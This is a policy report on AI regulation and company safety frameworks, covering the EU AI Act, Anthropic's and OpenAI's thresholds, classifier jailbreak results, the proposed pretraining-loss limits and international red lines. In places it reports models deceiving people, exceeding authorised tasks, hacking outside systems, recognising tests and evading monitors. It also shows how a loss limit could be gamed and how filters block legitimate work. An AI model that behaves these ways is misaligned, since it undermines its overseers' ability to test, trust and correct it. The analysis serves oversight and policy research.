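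The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Providers can use it to show how they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's briefing reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore challenge a signatory's criteria or margin without overcoming a legal presumption, though it would still need the expertise to argue with developers about their own models.

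### Are the bans too hedged?

Critics say the bans contain so many conditions and exceptions that they stop very little. AlgorithmWatch points out that police can still use crime-prediction systems if verifiable facts support the assessment, and that the ban on biometric sorting has an exception for law enforcement. The Act does not ban facial recognition on recorded footage, but it treats this as high-risk and generally requires a court or similar authority to approve it.

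Some of the qualifying words in these bans are arguably necessary. The ban on manipulation might cover much ordinary advertising if it did not include a condition about significant harm. Without the medical exception, the ban on inferring emotions could stop an employer from helping an autistic worker who wants software to read colleagues' expressions.

How much a qualifying word weakens a ban depends on how easily an inspector can check it. "Workplace" is easy to check, since an inspector can see whether a camera is in an office. "Materially distort" is much harder, because the regulator has to work out what somebody would have done without the software. "Solely" creates the same loophole as New York's definition of hiring software, because a police force might escape the ban by adding a few facts to a prediction that rests mostly on profiling. The ban on inferring workers' emotions is probably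 the closest to a usable red line, because its main conditions are where the software operates and what it infers.

### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

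In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the standard-setting process closely. Seven of its officials attend the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. But the Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity and said it had no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard met the legal requirements. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on November 27, 2026, that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness.

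Supporters of this process can reasonably say that civil servants don't know enough to write dozens of detailed standards, and that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. These arguments are persuasive when a standard sets out how to measure an AI system's error rate. They are much weaker when it sets how many wrongly rejected applicants society should tolerate, because engineers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide that.

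The risk management draft lets each provider set its own threshold. This is arguably worse than leaving the decision to the standards committee, because a provider profits directly from a generous threshold, while the committee includes people from competing companies and some from consumer groups. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed about advanced AI opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone. A company selling hiring software has the same conflict of interest as one developing advanced AI.

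If standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as standards do. The Commission could use them for the most sensitive systems. For example, it could set a maximum error rate for matching travellers' faces to their passports, a narrow use for which testers already have established metrics, and officials would then have to defend that number in public.

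### Keeping up with the technology

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models because it came a year and a half before ChatGPT. The rules for hiring software will apply more than six years after that proposal. By then, providers may be selling AI agents that recruit, interview and negotiate, and they will have to fit those agents into categories that lawmakers devised for software that sorts CVs.

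Lawmakers did plan for some of this by requiring the Commission to review the list of bans every year. Governments and the Parliament also took less than nine months to turn the deepfake ban from a last-minute amendment into a rule in force. Luck helped a lot, since a package of amendments was already under negotiation and several large countries supported the ban.

The compute threshold is easier to change. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Raising the threshold would exclude models that no longer stand out, while lowering it would cover efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 but also many harmless ones. Since the Commission can't do both with a single figure, it will probably have to rely more on its power to designate individual models, which requires it to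 judge what each model can do.

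## Capability limits that AI developers set for themselves

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies define their own tiers of acceptable risk, which several were already doing. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed. Each company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results. Such a limit matters only if the company keeps to it when that is expensive. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had provided some evidence on whether they would.

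### If-then commitments

The frameworks consist mainly of conditional promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic (2026) describes such promises as a way to handle risks that don't yet exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly. The company has to decide beforehand what it will do when a model can help a terrorist make a weapon, but it doesn't have to predict when that will happen.

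OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. Both companies, like Anthropic, have a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons.

| Company | Lower threshold for biology | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep filters, access controls and protection against theft in place |
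| OpenAI | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Write a safety case, which a company body reviews before general release |

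None of these definitions contains a number, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show "significant" or "meaningful" help. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids one problem with marginal risk, because a rival's new model can't raise the baseline. But OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the problem partly remains.

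OpenAI also has a higher threshold for models that could help an expert create a new kind of threat, and it requires safeguards for those models even during development. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its tests below the dangerous level, so it has time to respond before a model reaches that level.

### Anthropic's biology threshold

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the stricter safeguards in place.

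The first hard case was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had given small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, but it still switched on the stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These combined filters against dangerous biology questions and answers with tighter security against theft of the model. The company accepted this burden although the evidence was uncertain, as a precautionary threshold should require.

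Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the security half of ASL-3 a little easier to meet. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that the new wording exempted it from defending against sophisticated insiders and against insiders working for a state, whereas the old wording had explicitly exempted only insiders who were both. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but the timing illustrates how a company that writes the standard it has to meet can also loosen it.

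By February 2026, Anthropic had given up on clear answers about biological risk and wrote of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real people are more convincing, but they take so long that better models are released before the results are. Hong and colleagues published such a trial that month, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The result is reassuring about those models, but the trial didn't test newer ones.

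Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the biology threshold in two. The lower threshold covers people with basic training making known types of weapon. The higher one covers teams with expert help and moderate resources making new types of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which Anthropic says it had revised that May to "better track the threat model of concern". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

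The November judgement mattered less than one might expect. If a model crosses the higher threshold, the February policy commits Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers about the worst dangers. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security that could withstand much more capable thieves, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone.

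### How well the filters work

The same policy promises filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which makes the published results for those filters a rough minimum standard. The filters are separate AI models that check what a user asks and what the main model writes. In early 2025 Anthropic tested 10,000 artificially generated attacks on a version of Claude, and 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. With the filters, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the filtered version, and over about a week four of 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions.

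The filter can help prevent a catastrophe despite its 4.4% failure rate, because nobody can build a weapon from one answer. If an attacker needed ten answers and each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the attacker would need about 230 attempts on average, and Anthropic would have that many chances to notice and close the account. The filter's value therefore depends heavily on somebody watching the attempts. Misuse is no longer hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

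The attacks have also become more systematic. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe an automated system for finding ways past the biological weapons filters. Anthropic aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined performance of all the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. In October it declared the goal met, based on its own comparison of the system with outsiders' findings from April to September.

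Filters also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many of the newly permitted requests were dangerous, which we would need to know to judge whether the change was wise.

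Tests of a filter don't cover conversations in which the filter is switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic admitted that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably modest. But the gap occurred at the company with the most detailed framework in the industry, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

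### Why Anthropic rewrote its commitments

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

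| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Protecting models from state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
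| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, and if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger huge costs or a pause.

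The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely anyway. They came to see the rewrite fairly favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep, and because Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use. They still worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

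Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but a company that believes only rules for everyone can solve the problem should campaign hard for such rules. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic did less than its own collective action argument suggests. The argument could also justify continuing indefinitely, because every developer can sincerely say that it would pause if the others did.

In this report's terms, Anthropic kept its thresholds but gave up some of its limits. The clearest example is the threshold for models that could sabotage safety work inside an AI company. When a model reaches it, Anthropic's own plan is to publish a report on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. That is a disclosure rule much like New York's, though the readers are far more expert. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can.

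The policy has had five versions in less than five months, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as the current one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. It also includes a review by Claude of part of the risk assessment.

In October 2026 the outside evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is the subject of the automated research threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is much better than no outside check, since METR saw the evidence and could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take the conclusions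 on trust. In November Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). In response, the campaign group Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

### Scoring 12 company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

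A framework that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored 54%, so companies could triple the median score by copying one another. The gap was widest for governance, which covers questions such as who can stop a release: the median was 20%, and the combined framework would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Even the combined framework would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that low scores are partly due to immature science and not just reluctance.

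Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk against competitors'. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks help companies develop their own practice more than they help outsiders hold them to account.

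The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company could score well by promising a lot and doing little, or score badly because it hasn't described its good work. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the ideal framework used as the benchmark. A low score therefore partly reflects a company's disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain.

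Vague wording matters more now that some governments rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a voluntary promise into something like a legal limit written by the company itself. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause, and the law gives every company a reason to promise less.

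### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

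This is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back a flagship product because it failed the developer's own tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks, but even that is significant in this market. OpenAI reportedly held back the earlier model because of how it behaved, not because it had gained a dangerous ability, so a framework built only on capability thresholds might have allowed its release.

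The decision doesn't show that OpenAI always listens to its safety staff. The next day, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The White House accord

Also on September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

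1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

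None of these layers includes a threshold, meaning a capability, test score or level of risk at which a company must stop or add safeguards. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company monitors biological risk as it says it does, the company could still release a model no matter how high that risk was.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had no meaningful internal audit or independent oversight, and the accord does address this weakness. Auditors could be valuable even without a shared limit if they held each company to its own framework. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and the text refers only loosely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

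### What pretraining loss measures

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a number on which they could base one. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did:

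loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If the model gave the correct token a 50% chance, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 10% it adds 2.30, and at 99% only 0.01. A lower sum is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same thing.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI use abilities that come from this one process. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on text they had not seen in training. The figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

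| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects | 50% |

The differences in loss look tiny beside the changes in what the models can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's 13 published models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

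The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on its own code and recent models train more heavily on code. Later work on open-weight models, described below, makes this explanation less likely because it found that scores on code, web pages and other text rise and fall together.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", using perplexity alongside other measures, and to stay within them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expected today's alignment checks to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognising tests.

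Unlike the company frameworks, a limit on general ability would apply even to capabilities that developers hadn't anticipated or tested for. Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concern particular dangers that somebody has already thought of. Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what the next capabilities would be and that developers might not be testing for them.

Someone still has to choose the number, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Legislators setting a blood alcohol limit could look up how much crash risk rises between 0.05% and 0.08%, but nobody has such a curve for loss, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger begins. Concorde's regulators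 also guessed, but they had an accident rate to start from.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

### When the weaker model breaks the limit

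Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and are rewarded for doing them well.

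oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison. The index is Anthropic's own score for a model's overall capability after all its training. The last column applies a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.88.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index | With a limit at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
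| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would forbid GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit can't fix this, because o3 has the higher loss and any limit strict enough to forbid it would also forbid GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

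A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3, because reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 with hardly any change in loss. This weakens the argument for stopping GPT-4.5, which is that a cautious regulator might want to control base models before developers train them further. GPT-4.5 was a stronger base than o3's, and it would probably have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning.

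Pachocki did write "and other measurements", so Kaplan's example counts against loss as the only limit and not against loss as one of several.

### Different tokens and easy cheating

Two laboratories can report different average losses per token for models that predict equally well, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 910 on the same passage. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.91, the same as GPT-4's, while one that splits it into 1,300 has an average loss of 0.70, which is within Pachocki's range for transformative capabilities.

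Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. Each now tests on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

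Cheating is a harder problem, because an AI company would only have to make its model look worse than it is. That is much easier than making cars look cleaner than they are, as Volkswagen did. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

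Engineers could also evade the limit more subtly by making a model always give 5% of the probability to a meaningless token. Every correct token would then get 95% of its previous probability, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.68 would score 0.73 and stay on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. The engineers could remove the meaningless token before anyone used it, and the model would be exactly as capable as before.

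An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick, and a law could forbid such tricks, just as Clean Air Act rules forbid defeat devices. But Kaplan worried that ordinary choices about how to organise training or format the test can also raise the loss without weakening the model. A company could make those choices innocently, or claim to have done so. Davidmanheim thought that loss would still be harder to game than most alternatives, but that any limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

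One advantage of loss over tests of behaviour is that it is measured on the same task the model performs throughout pretraining, so there is no separate test for the model to detect. A regulator worried about models that behave well only during tests might accept considerable inconvenience to use it.

### Moving the effort elsewhere

Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more work into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considered this more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own preferred approach, but its argument is more credible because it rests partly on an admission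 against its own interest.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and separated the effect of loss, adjusted for different tokens, from the effect of release date. Among models with the same loss, scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is:

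6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%)

On these figures, holding loss constant for two years would let the index rise by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov calls this reduction the most a limit could achieve, and he isn't sure it applies to closed models. The true effect might well be smaller, because the companies in his data were spending heavily on pretraining and would have spent that money on everything else under a limit. Still, he says that halving the speed at which the index rises might be the right amount.

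Research would also continue during a pause. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the time to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit rose. For this reason, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred to limit computing power, which research also needs.

Limits on the computing power of individual training runs look less promising. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations, so some of the world's most capable models might not qualify, depending on how one counts the later stages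 of training. Stein-Perlman's limit would have to cover a company's experiments as well as its largest runs.

### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. On the first measure, o3 would have ranked above GPT-4.5. The other two are closer to what people fear, that AI will improve itself while nobody can tell what it is doing. Kaplan also wants to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

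They are also much harder to check than loss. A model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability from its testers. METR had just spent time inside Anthropic trying to measure the speed of research, and both remained very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

Any of these limits would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic can use such a model for its own research long before a limit on releases applies to it.

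## The campaign for international red lines on AI

A company that stops at its own limit may fall behind one that doesn't, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its implied promise to pause. Campaigners for international red lines want governments to solve this problem by forbidding the same few things everywhere.

### From Beijing to the UN

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings convened by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other leading computer scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines as the start of a longer list. No AI system should:

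1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines, or is likely to.

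Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the fifth, because a test for self-copying is useless if the model can hide that ability from its testers.

The scientists also outlined how to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. A country would get access to world markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the shared standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

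The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, brought their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the more than 200 signatories at the launch included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign has since counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories.

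One signatory is Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who later proposed common limits on pretraining loss. His signature suggests that some people building frontier models would welcome a rule that also bound their competitors, though it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

### Human uses and system behaviour

Some of the campaign's example red lines restrict what people may do with AI, and the others restrict what an AI system may do, whatever its user wants.

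| | Lines on uses | Lines on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | People and organisations using AI | Developers |
| Examples from the campaign | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, killing without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance | Copying itself without authorisation, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, continuing to run when humans have lost control and want to stop it |
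| Applied to impersonation | Nobody may direct a system to pose as a particular person | The system must never claim to be human, even when told to |
| When an authority can usually check | After somebody has used the system | Before release |

The impersonation example comes from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website by supporters of the campaign. Most of the EU's bans prohibit particular uses of AI, and these can work even when the technology is capable of the forbidden act. A red line on how an AI system behaves is harder to check but doesn't depend on every user obeying the law.

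Different groups also want different red lines. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for bans on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, while the Beijing scientists focused on systems that might escape control or help to kill large numbers of people. The term "red lines" covers both, which has helped the campaign grow but may make a treaty harder to write.

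### Harm that nobody can undo

Regulators often set limits only after people have been hurt. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, note that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths. Waiting for accidents is tolerable when each one is small, but nobody can withdraw an engineered virus once it has spread, or a model that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, therefore said at the campaign's launch that the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

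The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this reasoning in 1974. They showed that when a decision can't be reversed and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who isn't especially averse to risk.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 5% chance of instead causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The developer can release it now, or spend a year studying it and give up that year's benefits. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

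| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent, and the study would reveal the danger | 45 | 85.5 |
| The harm is permanent, but the study would reveal nothing | 45 | 35.5 |
| The developer could withdraw the model and limit the loss to 100, and the study would reveal the danger | 90 | 85.5 |

Waiting is better only in the first situation. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to forbid something until researchers understand it, provided they are likely to make progress, but not to forbid it permanently.

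The argument from irreversibility supports only part of the campaign's list. A government can abandon social scoring and a company can switch off a chatbot that pretends to be human, so the case for banning these practices has to rest on something else, such as people's rights.

### What rivals can agree on

Segerie's second argument was that countries can agree on what AI must never do even if they can't agree on what they want from it. The US and China want different things from AI, but neither wants a terrorist to start a pandemic or a machine to start a nuclear war. In 2024, their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

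The campaign's best precedents come from the Cold War, when the superpowers joined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons despite their hostility. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of all the weapons its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

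Rivals find it easiest to ban things that neither of them planned to do. Presidents Biden and Xi gave up little when they agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A ban on AI that improves itself would be much harder to accept, because companies in both the United States and China already use AI to speed up AI research, and each government would worry that the other was secretly breaking the ban.

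### The penalty for restraint

Two developers may each prefer to spend six months making a model safer. If only one does so, it loses customers and investors to the other, so both release early and regret it. A rule that delays them equally removes this disadvantage. Ordinary legislation can impose such a rule within one country, but a treaty is needed if the developers are in different countries and neither government will act alone.

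The rule works only if each side can see that the other is obeying it. A developer that suspects its rival of cheating has the same reason to hurry as before, and one that stops while its rival carries on is worse off than with no agreement. The case for the rule therefore depends on inspection, and the parties need to settle how it will work before they sign.

### Proving safety before release

Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a decision not to go ahead. New York's bias audits, which cannot end in such a decision, are a good example of an assessment without consequence. The Beijing scientists went further by putting the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

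The supporters' post on the OECD website admits that, for many current systems, developers probably can't prove that the system will stay within a red line. The heads of the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of November 29, 2026, that there were "no known methods" of ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If regulators demanded real proof, they would have to forbid frontier models.

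The OECD post accepts this consequence. It argues that developers who can't show that a system is safe must redesign it, and that the level of safety people need doesn't fall because engineers find it hard to reach. The post compares this with nuclear power, where it says operators must prove extraordinarily low failure probabilities before they can start a reactor. That overstates American practice, since the NRC's probability goals aren't conditions of a licence, but the general point is sound, as no company would be allowed to run a reactor on the grounds that it was too complicated to analyse.

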